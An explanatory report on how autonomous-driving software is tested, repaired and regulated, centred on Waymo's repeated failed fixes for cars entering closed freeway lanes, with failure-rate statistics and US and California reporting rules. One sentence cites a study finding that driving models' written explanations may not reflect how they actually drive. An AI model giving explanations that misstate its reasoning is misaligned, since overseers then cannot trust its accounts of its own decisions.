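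One partial solution is to grade the new plan without carrying it out. A common measure is the average distance between the plan and the path in the log, but this penalises a car for passing an obstacle on the left when the logged car passed safely on the right. Xu and colleagues instead had experts score three possible paths for each scene. A plan that stays close enough to one of these paths gets that path's full score, and the score falls quickly beyond that distance. At 40 km/h, a plan may be up to 4 metres ahead of or behind the scored path after three seconds and still get full marks. At 5 metres, a plan compared with a 10-point path gets only 5.6. One entry in their public contest had one of the smallest distance errors but a much lower expert score than most others.

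### Simulated traffic and generated scenes

Engineers test changes in the car's behavior with closed-loop simulation, in which the car's actions affect what happens next. Simulated road users replace the recorded ones, so the van in the example could brake. These simulated road users must also make human mistakes, since a van that always brakes in time would hide a real risk of rear-end collisions.

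In *Agent-driven Long-tail Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2026), annotators write prompts that tell each simulated road user how to behave, then adjust them until the behaviour looks right. They began with about 80 types of rare scenario and produced over 230 scenarios of more than 50 types on real maps. They left out types that depend mainly on appearance, such as potholes and small debris, so better simulated drivers would do little to test whether a car can see a hazard such as a chain.

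If the simulated car takes a different path from the recorded one, its sensors would view the street from a different angle, so the simulator has to produce new sensor data. Many simulators reconstruct the scene in three dimensions from the log. According to Waymo (2026), the reconstruction breaks down when the new route is too different from the recorded one, because the cameras never recorded parts of the scene. A learned world model generates the missing views. Waymo's model produces both camera and lidar data, and engineers can use it to change the weather, the road layout or the behaviour of other road users. They could turn a single chain collision into hundreds of tests, for example at dusk, in rain or with a cyclist alongside.

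*NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) describes a world model that generates scenes in real time as the driving software acts. Tesla's simulator generates eight camera views at once, can insert a pedestrian, and lets engineers test new models on past failures, according to Merritt's summary of an October 2025 talk by Ashok Elluswamy, the company's head of AI (*A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, 2025). Most deployed systems still rely on something closer to reconstructing scenes from driving logs and altering the traffic in them, according to kashyap7x in *World Modeling for Physical AI*.

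A generated scene can look convincing and still be wrong, so engineers have to test the simulator too. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) reports two checks on 90 events. In the first, the simulated car followed the human driver's recorded path and completed every event. In the second, the researchers gave the planner original images and the simulator's versions of them. The planned positions four seconds ahead differed by a median of 0.15 metres, and the decision to go or stop was the same in 99.0% of frames. The two sets of plans agreed well, but the other road users in this simulation still followed the log, so it would have had the same problem with the van.

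The checks are also easiest to pass near the recorded path. *HelloWorld* (2026) points out that, as a simulation continues, the driving model acts on generated images while the world model builds on its own earlier output, so small errors can grow. Dangerous driving is hard to simulate because most logs show careful driving, so a simulator might show a bad plan ending safely. *ReSim* (Yang, 2025) presents a world model that can also simulate the results of hazardous actions, and reports that it follows commanded actions over 50% better.

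Waymo's driving software, simulator and Critic all derive from the same underlying model, so they may share its weaknesses. If that model represents thin chains poorly, the simulator may draw them badly, the car may miss them and the Critic may not flag the error. Better images will not remove this problem. Waymo warns that without a good Critic the driving software would in effect be evaluating itself, but a Critic derived from the same model only partly solves this. Real recordings and track tests with a real chain provide a more independent check.

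A developer can simulate a scene and still not test the version of it that its cars will meet on the road. In February 2026, Waymo published a simulation of a flooded street with furniture floating in it. Two months later, one of its cars drove into a flooded road in San Antonio.

### Testing for side effects

A regression test runs the old and new software on the same scenarios. Engineers have to compare the results scenario by scenario, because totals can hide new failures. If the old version fails 200 of 10,000 scenarios and the new one fails 180, the new version may have fixed 60 failures and introduced 40. Engineers should examine all 40, since one new failure near a pedestrian can matter more than fixing 60 failures that only delayed the car.

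The scenarios should include every past fault, a large random sample of ordinary driving, and cases that resemble the fault but require the opposite response. For chains, the similar cases would include open gates, overhead cables and the shadow of a railing. The tests must also run the complete system, because tests of separate components could have missed the school-bus regression.

Engineers should keep some real events out of the repair work and use them only for testing. With 16 barrier collisions, they might develop the repair on ten and test it on the other six, though six passes would prove little. Simulated variations add more tests, but 300 variations of one collision all involve the same chain and entrance, so they are much weaker evidence than 300 separate events.

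Waymo applies twelve acceptance criteria before it releases a safety-relevant update, according to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025). A staged rollout then limits the harm from anything the tests missed.

### Modular and end-to-end systems

The search for the first wrong output depends on the software having separate components, as a modular system does. An end-to-end system uses one neural network to drive directly from sensor data, so engineers may have no list of detected objects to inspect. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as companies developing such systems. Supporters of these systems hope that more data and better models will handle situations for which nobody wrote a rule.

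Modular systems are easier to diagnose than end-to-end models because engineers can tell whether the car failed to detect a chain or detected it but didn't stop, and so what to repair. With an end-to-end model, they can change the input and watch the output, for example by making the chain thicker until the car stops. *CorrectAD* (2025) automates part of the diagnosis by using a language model to attribute a collision to the foreground, the background or the weather. This helps engineers choose new training data, but it doesn't identify the error inside the network.

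Some driving models also explain their decisions in words. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026), which introduces a dataset of 1,000 rare scenarios, finds that such models may not drive as their explanations imply. An explanation that mentions the chain is therefore weak evidence that the chain influenced the driving.

It is less clear which design is easier to repair without side effects. A new rule in a modular system changes a known piece of code, while retraining an end-to-end network can alter its behaviour in any situation. But rules and components interact, as the school-bus regression showed, and a system with thousands of them becomes hard to change safely. Waymo says its early collection of specialised models would have been impossible to maintain at scale. Comparing the number of regressions per repair in both kinds of system would settle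 the question, but none of these studies includes that comparison.

Waymo argues that pure end-to-end systems do not meet its safety standard. It has the most driverless experience, but Axios points out that it also has a commercial interest in the argument, because high standards favour the company with a head start. Waymo could describe the utility pole fault precisely within three weeks, which suggests that inspectable components help with diagnosis, but they did not make the repair for chains and gates quick.

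Waymo now uses a design between the two. It trains the whole system together. The components exchange learned numerical codes that people can't read, but the system also produces a readable list of objects and road features. A separate layer checks each planned path against physical limits and traffic law. Engineers can therefore inspect much more than they could in a pure end-to-end system.

However, the readable list may not contain everything that influenced the car. If a chain is on the list and the car still drives through it, the error could be in the numerical codes. Adding a missing chain to the list by hand is a less reliable test, because the codes would still represent a road without a chain. Engineers would have to alter the original images and lidar data instead, then check that both the list and the planned path change.

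## How can anyone tell that a fix has worked?

A repair can pass every test before release and still fail on the road. In April 2026, Waymo's cars drove into freeway lanes closed for roadworks. The company tried three times to stop this between April and November, and after each attempt its cars entered closed lanes again.

### Waymo and the closed freeway lanes

Waymo had offered freeway rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix since November 2025, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. On 11 April 2026, one of its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into a work zone that the road authority had planned in advance. Five more did so on 19 April. Waymo's recall report to NHTSA states that its Field Safety Committee restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how its cars detect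 and respond to closures.

On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo said the software may have either failed to recognise the work zone or given too much weight to avoiding another hazard. In the second case, a car might, for example, move away from a lorry drifting towards it and treat the gap between two cones as free road.

The committee restricted freeway driving again the next day. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami (SFist, 2026). On 8 June its Safety Board decided on a recall of 3,871 vehicles (26E035). Waymo began updating the cars' software on 16 June and had updated every driverless car by 29 June. The new software was meant to recognise work zones better, give them more priority over other hazards, and slow the car when it might be in one. Waymo also improved its information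 about planned closures and gave remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered one.

Waymo says it began returning to freeways on 25 June, nine days after the first updates. The press did not report the return until a month later, in Holt's (2026) *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*. The first weeks were probably a small trial.

*Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that eight more cars entered closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November. According to Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026), Waymo narrowed its ODD on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to freeway closures. Three days later, three cars drove into lanes closed with cones.

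California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. It cited two incidents, dated 5 and 6 November in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026). In the first, three cars, presumably among the eight, entered a closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. In the second, a car on Interstate 280 tried to pass police who were running a traffic break, in which a patrol car zigzags slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back, for instance while a crew removes debris (Hogan, *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*).

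Waymo then took its driverless cars off freeways nationwide. On 19 November it filed recall 26E086, which covers 4,488 vehicles, along with the recall about police directing traffic by hand. Rivers reports that at the end of November Waymo was still working on a remedy for the closed-lane problem, and staying off freeways was the only protection in place.

The table sets out what each measure changed and, judging by later events, what it left exposed.

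| Measure | What it changed | What it left exposed |
|---|---|---|
| April restriction and mitigations | Awareness of closures and response to them | Gaps between cones; conflicts with other hazards |
| June software and operating changes | Recognition, priority, speed, planned closures, remote help | Work zones that the car still failed to recognise or avoid |
| Narrower ODD, 6 November | The number of closures the cars would meet | Behaviour at any closure they still met |
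| Freeway suspension, November | All driverless freeway driving | The fault itself, which remains in the software |

The June repair was the most ambitious, but several parts of it worked only if the car detected a possible work zone, so a car that failed to detect one would not slow down for it. In KJZZ's *Waymo pulled its driverless cars from all U.S. freeways. Here's why* (2026), Andrew Hawkins, transport editor of The Verge, describes one car that rolled through a construction site without braking. The June software also improved the response to emergency vehicles, but only when the car detected a possible work zone, so it would not have helped with a traffic break on an open road.

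Hawkins also points out that latency becomes a serious problem for remote help at 70 mph (113 km/h). Remote staff can help a car leave a closure after it has slowed or stopped, but they can rarely stop it from entering.

Some of the autumn entries may not be evidence that the June repair failed. The June recall covered only Waymo's fifth-generation system, while the November recall covers the fifth and sixth. If sixth-generation cars accounted for most of the autumn entries, Waymo may have repaired one system and then released another with a similar weakness. Separate counts for the two generations would show whether they did.

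### How many clean encounters are enough?

The eight entries in recall 26E086 begin on 1 October, more than three months after Waymo started returning to freeways. If there were none before that date, the June repair would have seemed successful all summer. That clean record would be stronger evidence that the repair worked if the cars had encountered many closures than if they had encountered few.

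Suppose a car has a probability $p$ of entering a closed lane each time it meets a closure, and that encounters are independent. The chance of $n$ clean encounters in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit on the rate is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

To show that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, a company needs about 30,000 encounters without a failure, because any higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 20,000 takes about 60,000 such encounters. A single failure sharply raises the number required.

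| Entries observed | Encounters needed to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 47,400 |
| 2 | 63,000 |
| 3 | 77,500 |

Waymo does not publish how many closures its cars encounter. If the fleet encountered 1,000 a week, reaching 30,000 without an entry would take 30 weeks. The 14 weeks from 25 June to the end of September would give 14,000 encounters without an entry, and an upper limit on the entry rate of about 1 in 4,700. But eight entries in the next five weeks or so would be a rate of about 1 in 660, and at that rate we would expect about 21 entries in the earlier 14 weeks.

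A gap that large would need an explanation. The cars may have encountered far fewer closures in summer, since freeway service returned gradually and reached Austin only in September. A later software release could have introduced a regression, or field monitoring may have missed some summer entries. Each explanation calls for a different response, and the total of eight isn't enough to tell them apart.

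It takes less evidence to show that a repair has helped than to show that the remaining risk is acceptable. Let $r_0$ be the failure rate per encounter before the repair, and assume that engineers know it exactly. After $n$ clean encounters, they can be 95% confident that the repair has removed at least this share of failures:

$$1 - \frac{3}{n\,r_0}$$

If the old software entered one closure in 500, then 3,000 encounters in which the new software enters none show a reduction of at least 50%. Without any improvement, a clean run that long would happen only about once in 400 tries. The repair therefore almost certainly reduced the failure rate, but the new software could still fail half as often as the old. With 30,000 clean encounters, the minimum reduction rises to 95%.

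These figures assume that encounters are independent, but Waymo's entries were not. Of the 24 entries in the two recalls, 15 happened on three days. Cars that meet the same cones tend to behave alike, so ten cars passing one closure safely is closer to one test than to ten. If ten cars pass each closure on average, 30,000 encounters cover only 3,000 different closures, and the cautious conclusion would be that cars wrongly enter fewer than one closure in 1,000.

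Bursts also distort comparisons of the weeks before and after a repair. A company usually acts just after a bad day, and quieter days usually follow even if nobody changes the software. Engineers can reduce this problem by replaying the sensor data from each clean encounter through the old software. If the old version would have planned a path into the closed lane in 40 of those encounters, and the new version avoided the lane in all 40, the repair prevented 40 errors. The quiet period is little evidence that the repair worked if the old version would have avoided the lane every time too.

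### Why encounters are a better measure than miles

Companies usually report safety per mile, but a rate per mile mixes two different things:

$$\frac{\text{entries}}{\text{mile}} = \frac{\text{closures met}}{\text{mile}} \times \frac{\text{entries}}{\text{closure met}}$$

A restriction reduces how often cars meet a hazard, and a software repair reduces the chance that they mishandle it when they do. Suppose cars drive a million freeway miles, meet 2,000 closures and enter one in 500, which makes four entries. If better information about planned roadworks then lets them avoid all but 200 closures over the same distance, the expected number of entries falls to 0.4. That is 90% fewer entries per mile, but a car that meets a closure is as likely to drive into it as before.

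Avoiding closures is still worthwhile because it prevents entries, but it does not show that the software has improved. It also means that evidence accumulates more slowly. At 200 closures per million miles, the fleet has to drive ten times as far to reach 30,000 encounters.

Encounters with road closures are harder to count than miles, because a car does not log a closure it fails to recognise. Comparing the cars' recorded positions with road authorities' closure schedules works better than relying on the cars' logs, and reports from work crews and police can add the unplanned closures.

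Some closures are also harder than others. Clubic's *Mais pourquoi les robotaxis de Waymo galèrent-ils autant sur l'autoroute ?* reports that Philip Koopman told The Verge that Waymo's cars stumble over subtle details such as a gap between two cones. Koopman blames a move to end-to-end AI, a diagnosis Waymo has not confirmed. If only 1% of closures have a wide gap between cones, 30,000 clean encounters include just 300 with such a gap, and the upper limit on the failure rate for those closures is as high as 1 in 100.

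Crash counts are a worse measure than crash rates because they don't account for how far the cars drove. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars were involved in 536 of the 572 autonomous-vehicle crashes recorded in California by 19 November. This mostly reflects Waymo's share of the state's driverless traffic. Nationally, *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) estimates that incidents involving injury or property damage fell from 9.4 per million autonomous miles in 2024 to 5.4 in 2025. The number of incidents still rose by a factor of 1.9 because mileage grew about 3.3-fold. These rates are approximate because the mileage is extrapolated from milestones that Waymo has announced.

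### Simulation, test tracks and near misses

Companies don't want to wait 30 weeks, so engineers look for faster evidence. Waymo returned to freeways nine days after it began installing the June software. Its evidence then must have come mainly from simulation, track tests and drives with a person behind the wheel, because it had suspended the service that would have produced driverless encounters.

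A simulator can generate 100,000 closures overnight. If the new software handles them all, its failure rate is below 3 in 100,000 for closures like the simulated ones. Suppose closures like these make up 95% of real ones, and the software fails at 1 in 100 of the rest. The real failure rate would then be at least 1 in 2,000, and no number of further simulated runs would reveal it.

Engineers can at least check that the simulator reproduces the original fault. They should first run the old software through simulated copies of the 24 known entries into closed lanes. If the old software stays out of those lanes, the simulation is missing whatever caused the failures, and a clean result for the new software is weak evidence that the fix worked.

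On a closed course, the cones, sensors and brakes are real, and staff can copy the exact spacing of the cones from a recorded failure. But 200 runs without a failure only put the failure rate below 1.5% for the layouts on the course. Track tests also need other vehicles to cover the May fault, in which the software may have prioritized another hazard over the cones.

Self-driving cars nearly enter closed lanes more often than they actually enter them, so tracking near misses reveals sooner whether a fix has worked. One useful measure is a car's distance from the first cone when it starts to leave a closing lane. If the median distance rises from 90 metres to 180 metres after a repair, a car travelling at 105 km/h has about six seconds before it reaches the cone, instead of three. A few hundred encounters would be enough to establish that change.

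This measure detects late recognition, but if a car never notices the cones, its software won't record a near miss. The median can also improve while the worst cases stay the same. Engineers should therefore look at the most delayed one or two per cent of reactions as well as the median. They should also measure the distance to cones that people or slower software have marked in the recordings afterwards.

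A vehicle that enters a closed lane without a collision can still be a near miss for a road worker. According to The Straits Times, Waymo knew of no collisions or injuries in the eleven autumn entries, but that is too few to show that entering a closed lane is safe. Even if one entry in 20 led to a collision, there would be a 57% chance of seeing none in eleven entries. With no collisions in eleven entries, the 95% upper limit on the collision rate is about one in four.

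### Waymo's overall safety record

Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, and the evidence for this is much stronger than the evidence about closed lanes. The main peer-reviewed comparison, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covers 56.7 million miles with nobody behind the wheel. It divides crashes into eleven types and builds its human benchmarks from state mileage data and police-reported crashes. Human Progress's summary puts the reductions in crashes with a reported injury, relative to those benchmarks, at 96% at intersections, 93% for single-vehicle crashes, 92% for crashes with pedestrians and 82% for crashes with cyclists.

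Waymo did the study itself, so independent results are important. In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, found that Waymo's vehicles had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, according to Streetsblog USA (2026). Waymo's rate for all crashes was 76% lower in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco, possibly because of inconsistencies in which crashes count as reportable to the police.

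Insurance claims avoid some of that problem, because people file them whether or not police attend. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a comparison over 25.3 million Waymo miles, which found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than for the overall driving population. The reductions were still 86% and 90% when the comparison was with recent cars with driver-assistance features, so better vehicles explain little of the advantage.

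*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types without using mileage, so it cannot show whether a company crashes less often. However, its result fits the pattern in Waymo's crash rates. Intersection and single-vehicle crashes, where Waymo's rates fell most, also make up a smaller share of its crashes.

These comparisons have limits. Police never hear about many minor human crashes, so researchers must either correct the human figures or compare only more serious crashes. The human average also includes drivers who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. The peer-reviewed study appeared in May 2025, six months before Waymo opened freeway rides to the public. Its percentages describe city driving and may not hold on freeways, where cross traffic is rare, speeds are higher and human drivers have fewer crashes per mile.

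Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, including 92.1 million in Phoenix and 82.4 million in the Bay Area. These totals are not enough to judge its freeway driving. For that, researchers would need separate counts of freeway miles and crashes, and a human benchmark from the same freeways.

### Safer on average, with a recurring defect

An overall injury rate is almost useless for judging whether a particular fix has worked, because a fleet can have a low rate and still have a recurring defect. Suppose human drivers have 4 injury crashes per million miles and a driverless fleet has 0.8. Over 208 million miles a year, the fleet has about 166 injury crashes where human drivers would have had 832. If its cars also hit one road worker a year in a closed lane, the total rises to 167. Nobody could detect that increase in the annual figures, or the decrease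 after a successful repair.

The average also combines risks to different people. Passengers and other drivers gain most from fewer crashes at intersections, while road workers bear most of the risk when cars enter closed lanes. If human drivers entered one in every 100,000 closed lanes they reached and robotaxis entered one in every 1,000, a robotaxi would be 100 times as likely as a human driver to enter a closed lane it reached. None of the comparisons with human drivers measures how often cars enter closed lanes, so the true ratio could be much higher or lower.

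Supporters of the human benchmark can reply that taking driverless cars off freeways can also lead to injuries. If a suspension moved 500,000 freeway miles a week to human drivers, and they had 1 injury crash per million miles compared with 0.4 for the driverless cars, it would cause about 16 extra injury crashes a year. At the autumn pace, Waymo's cars would enter about 100 closed lanes a year. Assuming injuries in a closed lane were no worse than in other crashes, the suspension would reduce total harm only if at least one in six of those entries injured somebody.

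The crash rates in the example are invented, so it cannot settle whether the suspension was worthwhile, but it shows what the disagreement is about. Eleven harmless entries do not rule out an injury rate of one in six entries. A car that hits a worker at freeway speed will also usually do much more harm than an ordinary injury crash. If it did ten times as much, the suspension would be worthwhile even if only one entry in 64 caused an injury. Waymo's injury rate on freeways is also missing, and it could be well above or below the 0.4 in the example.

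Critics of the human benchmark, such as Streetsblog USA, call it far too low. Hogan expects that Waymo's cars would usually avoid hitting anyone even after passing a police roadblock, but argues that even a small chance of a runaway robotaxi is unacceptable to regulators and to Waymo. A higher standard also makes practical sense because thousands of cars in a fleet repeat the same mistake until engineers correct it, whereas human drivers make many unrelated mistakes that no single repair can prevent. A company that can remove a known danger should do so, even if its cars are safer than human drivers at intersections.

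Comparing the cars' overall performance with that of human drivers is a good test of whether a driverless service should exist at all. A better test of a fix is how often the cars still fail in the situation that led to the recall, compared with an attentive driver in the same situation. Even matching that driver may not be enough if a further repair would be cheap and wouldn't make the cars worse in other situations.

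California's conditions follow the narrower approach. CBS News reports that the DMV will review evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. The announced conditions don't specify a maximum failure rate or a number of encounters, so people could disagree about when the evidence is sufficient.

Waymo can still collect such evidence because it is continuing freeway tests with specialists behind the wheel. Its test cars can seek out closures instead of waiting for them to turn up on customers' routes. Fifty cars that each encountered five closures a night would have 1,750 encounters a week and reach 30,000 in about 17 weeks, although they would have to keep finding different closures. Specialists would also sometimes take over before it was clear what the car would do. It would be cautious to count each takeover near a closure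 as an entry unless a replay clearly shows otherwise. With three takeovers counted this way, Waymo would need 77,500 encounters, or 44 weeks of testing, to show a rate below 1 in 10,000.

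## What do regulators need to see?

California's DMV will have to decide when Waymo's evidence is good enough for its driverless cars to return to the freeways. For that, a regulator has to judge what happened, how often it happens, why, what the company changed, and whether the change worked. A recording can show what happened, but working out how often it happens also requires counting the occasions when it could have happened. The evidence of the cause is in the company's logs and code. To judge whether the change worked, the regulator needs the failure rate before and after it, measured the same way.

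The table compares the main sets of rules. The UN regulation is not yet in force, and Britain still has to work out much of the detail of its rules.

| Rules | Reportable events | Deadline | Required data | Main powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US crash order | Crashes with the system on in the last 30 seconds | 5 days if serious, otherwise the 15th of the next month | Crash details, software version, ODD status, a narrative | Fines, questions, investigations |
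| US recall law | Safety defects | 5 working days after the company decides there is a defect | Vehicles affected, defect, chronology, remedy | Fines, ordering a recall |
| California | Crashes, cars stuck in a lane, Level 3 system failures, police notices, recalls | As above for crashes; 24 or 72 hours for police notices; same day for recalls; quarterly for the rest | Crash reports, miles per vehicle, details of stoppages, a safety case | Restricting, suspending or revoking a permit |
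| UN Regulation No. 185 (pending) | Safety-relevant events in service | Prompt for serious events, periodic for the rest | Safety case, safety management, monitoring results | Refusing or withdrawing approval |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Safety-relevant events in service | Prompt for serious events, periodic for the rest | Test results, safety management, monitoring results | Refusing or withdrawing approval |
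| Britain's 2024 Act | Awaiting secondary rules | Awaiting secondary rules | Safety information that the regulator demands | Fines, suspension, prosecution |
| China | Software updates, safety defects | Before an update goes out | What the update changes and which vehicles get it | Blocking an update, ordering a recall |

### Federal crash reports

In the United States, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) sets the rules for reporting crashes. It runs from June 2025 to April 2028 and applies only to companies that NHTSA has named, which numbered 106 in May 2026. These companies must report a crash on a public road if their ADS or Level 2 driver assistance was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended.

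A company has five calendar days to report a crash in which somebody dies or goes to hospital, an air bag inflates, or any vehicle hits a pedestrian, a cyclist or another person outside a car. For an automated driving system (ADS), the same deadline applies if a vehicle needs towing. Less serious ADS crashes go into a monthly report. If the damage is $1,000 or less, the company reports the crash only if its vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved.

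The reporting period starts when the company hears of a crash from any source, including the press, even if it has not yet checked the facts. Late, incomplete or untruthful reports can bring penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

The 30-second window covers crashes that happen just after an ADS shuts down, which a rule counting only systems still running at impact would miss. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) describes a Pony.ai test car that hit a road divider and a traffic sign in October 2021. A tiny rounding error had made its ADS shut down, and the car crashed within 2.5 seconds.

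The order does not require companies to report mileage, so nobody can tell from the reports alone whether the 1,352 crashes in California since 2021 reflect worse driving than the 435 in Arizona. NHTSA also warns that, under earlier versions of the order, companies sometimes labelled driver assistance as an ADS or an ADS as driver assistance, so even the raw counts may be inaccurate.

The other gap is dangerous driving that does not end in a crash. Waymo knew of no collisions from the school-bus fault or from its cars entering closed freeway lanes in the autumn, so the order did not cover these events. If a self-driving car brakes hard for no reason and the driver behind bumps into it, doing $800 of damage, the company also does not have to report the crash, because its own car did not hit anything.

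NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) replies to requests to widen the order. The agency calls the reports an early warning that helps it decide where to look, and says it can ask for mileage when it investigates. That works for a single alarming crash but less well for a slow rise in crashes across a fleet, because without mileage the agency cannot tell a worsening fault from a growing fleet. NHTSA is keeping the order unchanged for now but plans to turn it into a permanent regulation, which would reopen the question of whether to widen it.

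### Defect investigations

NHTSA's defects office can open a preliminary evaluation before any crash has happened, based on a complaint or a news story. It can then move to a deeper engineering analysis and press the company for a recall. After a recall, it can open a recall query to check the remedy, as it did over school buses in November 2026.

NHTSA had little information when it opened the school-bus investigation in October 2025. The opening form listed one incident, from the media, and no complaints from the public or reports from the manufacturer. For ordinary cars, owners' complaints are a major source of warnings, but a robotaxi company owns its whole fleet and has no reason to file complaints about its own vehicles. Passengers and bystanders can complain, if they know they can. The agency also put the number of vehicles at 2,000, while the recall two months later covered 3,067.

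Once an investigation is open, NHTSA can demand logs, video and mileage under threat of a fine. But it is slow to get cars off the road, because it has no permit to suspend and ordering a recall against a company's will takes a long time. A state that issues permits can take cars off the road the same day by suspending them.

### A recall report, field by field

Part 573 of the federal vehicle safety regulations specifies what a company must report after deciding that its product has a safety defect. The table lists what Waymo reported for the school-bus recall and what a regulator would still need to ask.

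| Field | Waymo's entry | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Number potentially involved | 3,067 | Miles driven and school buses encountered |
| Estimated percentage with the defect | 100% | How often the fault occurred |
| Production dates | 20 August to 5 November 2025, the dates of two software releases | How many cars ran the faulty release in each week |
| Description of the defect | The car could decide that it was blocking a bus and drive on | The share of encounters in which it did so |
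| Safety risk | A higher risk of collision than if the car had stayed put; no collisions | Any estimate of that risk, and how close the cars came to children |
| Cause | Blank | Why tests before the release did not catch the fault |
| Warning that can occur | Blank | Whether riders or remote staff could have noticed anything |
| Supplier and purchasers | Blank | Nothing important |
| Chronology | First known event on 22 September, recall decision on 2 December, 12 citations | The total number of events, weekly rates, any restriction in the meantime |
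| Remedy | New software that keeps the car stopped, plus "other enhancements" | The tests that it passed, and what the other enhancements were |
| Reimbursement, owner notices and schedule | None needed, since Waymo owned and had updated every car | Failures since the update |

Waymo left the field for the cause blank but explained the cause under the description of the defect, so the omission is less serious than it looks. The "100%" entry matters more because it shows that the field suits hardware but not software. A bad batch of bolts might affect 3% of the cars, but every car with the same release has the same software fault. For software, the answer will therefore nearly always be 100%, whatever the risk.

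According to the chronology in Waymo's Part 573 report to NHTSA, the company's engineers studied "increased rates" of events, its Safety Board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses, and the hotfix followed "successful validation". The report gives no figures for any of these. Part 573 requires test results when a vehicle fails a specific federal standard, but not for a defect like this one, so Waymo could leave them out and still comply. The report also doesn't name the enhancements, so if violations had stopped after the update, nobody outside Waymo could have said which change stopped them.

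The report therefore explains well what the cars did, why they did it and what Waymo changed, but it doesn't establish how often the fault occurred or whether the repair worked. It would be much more useful with one more page giving the number of encounters and failures in the four weeks before the update and the four weeks after it, the tests the new software passed and failed, and any interim restrictions. If the fleet meets 4,000 stopped school buses a week, four weeks without a failure would put the rate below about 1 in 5,300. That is far from proof of safety, but a single failure in those weeks would have warned NHTSA about the remedy months earlier.

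### California's 2026 rules

California comes closest to collecting what a regulator needs. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, part of a package adopted on 28 April 2026, requires companies to send the state the full federal crash report by the federal deadline. This duty would still apply if the federal government dropped its own order. Companies must report every quarter how many miles each vehicle drove in autonomous mode, so the DMV can calculate crash rates. They must also send the DMV any Part 573 report on the day they file it.

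Regulators introduced the new reports on stoppages because robotaxis had been blocking streets for years. For each "immobilization", a company must give the road's speed limit, how many minutes the car stood there before a human drove it, and what the company tried before that. It must also state whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle, stood on railway tracks, or was one of several that stopped together.

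The definition is too narrow, though. According to the California State Assembly, a stop counts only if the car is in a traffic lane and somebody has to retrieve it or drive it, on the spot or remotely. At most 64 of the 1,593 long stops that Waymo's cars made in the San Francisco power cut would have counted. If a car blocks a junction for 20 minutes while it waits for a remote agent's advice, and then drives itself away, the stop does not count. Also counting every stop of more than, say, five minutes in a traffic lane would cover the problem the city complained about.

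Since 1 July 2026, a police officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law can issue a notice of noncompliance. The company must pass it to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks it urgent. The notices record violations that never become crashes, which is where the federal order is weakest. But a notice carries no penalty, and police have no clear way to check that it reached the DMV. The notices also miss any violation that no officer sees.

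Companies must now answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds. When an official asks them to keep their cars out of an area, they have two minutes to direct the cars to leave or avoid it. The DMV can demand further details of an incident, including the software version, video and a list of all similar incidents, and can suspend a company that doesn't respond.

The most important change is in enforcement. Until April, the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit, so when Cruise's taxis were blocking fire crews in August 2023, the DMV had to negotiate a voluntary halving of the fleet. It can now reduce the number of cars, ban them from an area or a type of road, limit their hours, prohibit driving in bad weather, or require a person on board. It normally has to give 30 days' notice, but it can act at once against an "imminent hazard", as it did with the freeway ban. California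 DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines such a hazard as a substantial likelihood of severe injury before an investigation could finish. The company can then request a hearing, which must take place within 21 days.

A milder penalty is easier to use, so the DMV should be able to act earlier than it did with Cruise. But the rules, like the conditions of the freeway ban, are vague about how much evidence a company needs before the DMV will lift a restriction.

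Another clause could discourage companies from filing recalls promptly, because it lets the DMV immediately suspend any vehicles under an open federal recall of their driving software. Waymo filed the school-bus recall after it had updated every car, but it filed the November recall over closed lanes with no repair ready. A company without a repair is more exposed to suspension, so it has a reason to put off deciding that there is a defect until it has one. The federal deadline does not prevent this, because it runs from the company's own decision. The DMV could weaken the incentive by making clear that it will not suspend a company that files early and restricts its cars itself.

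### The UN, the EU, Britain and China

In most countries outside the United States, an authority must examine and approve a vehicle type before anyone may sell it, a system called type approval. On 24 June 2026, a UN forum adopted a regulation for countries that use this system and a parallel technical text that other countries can write into their own law. The United States said in January it intended to publish a draft of the technical text for public comment, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

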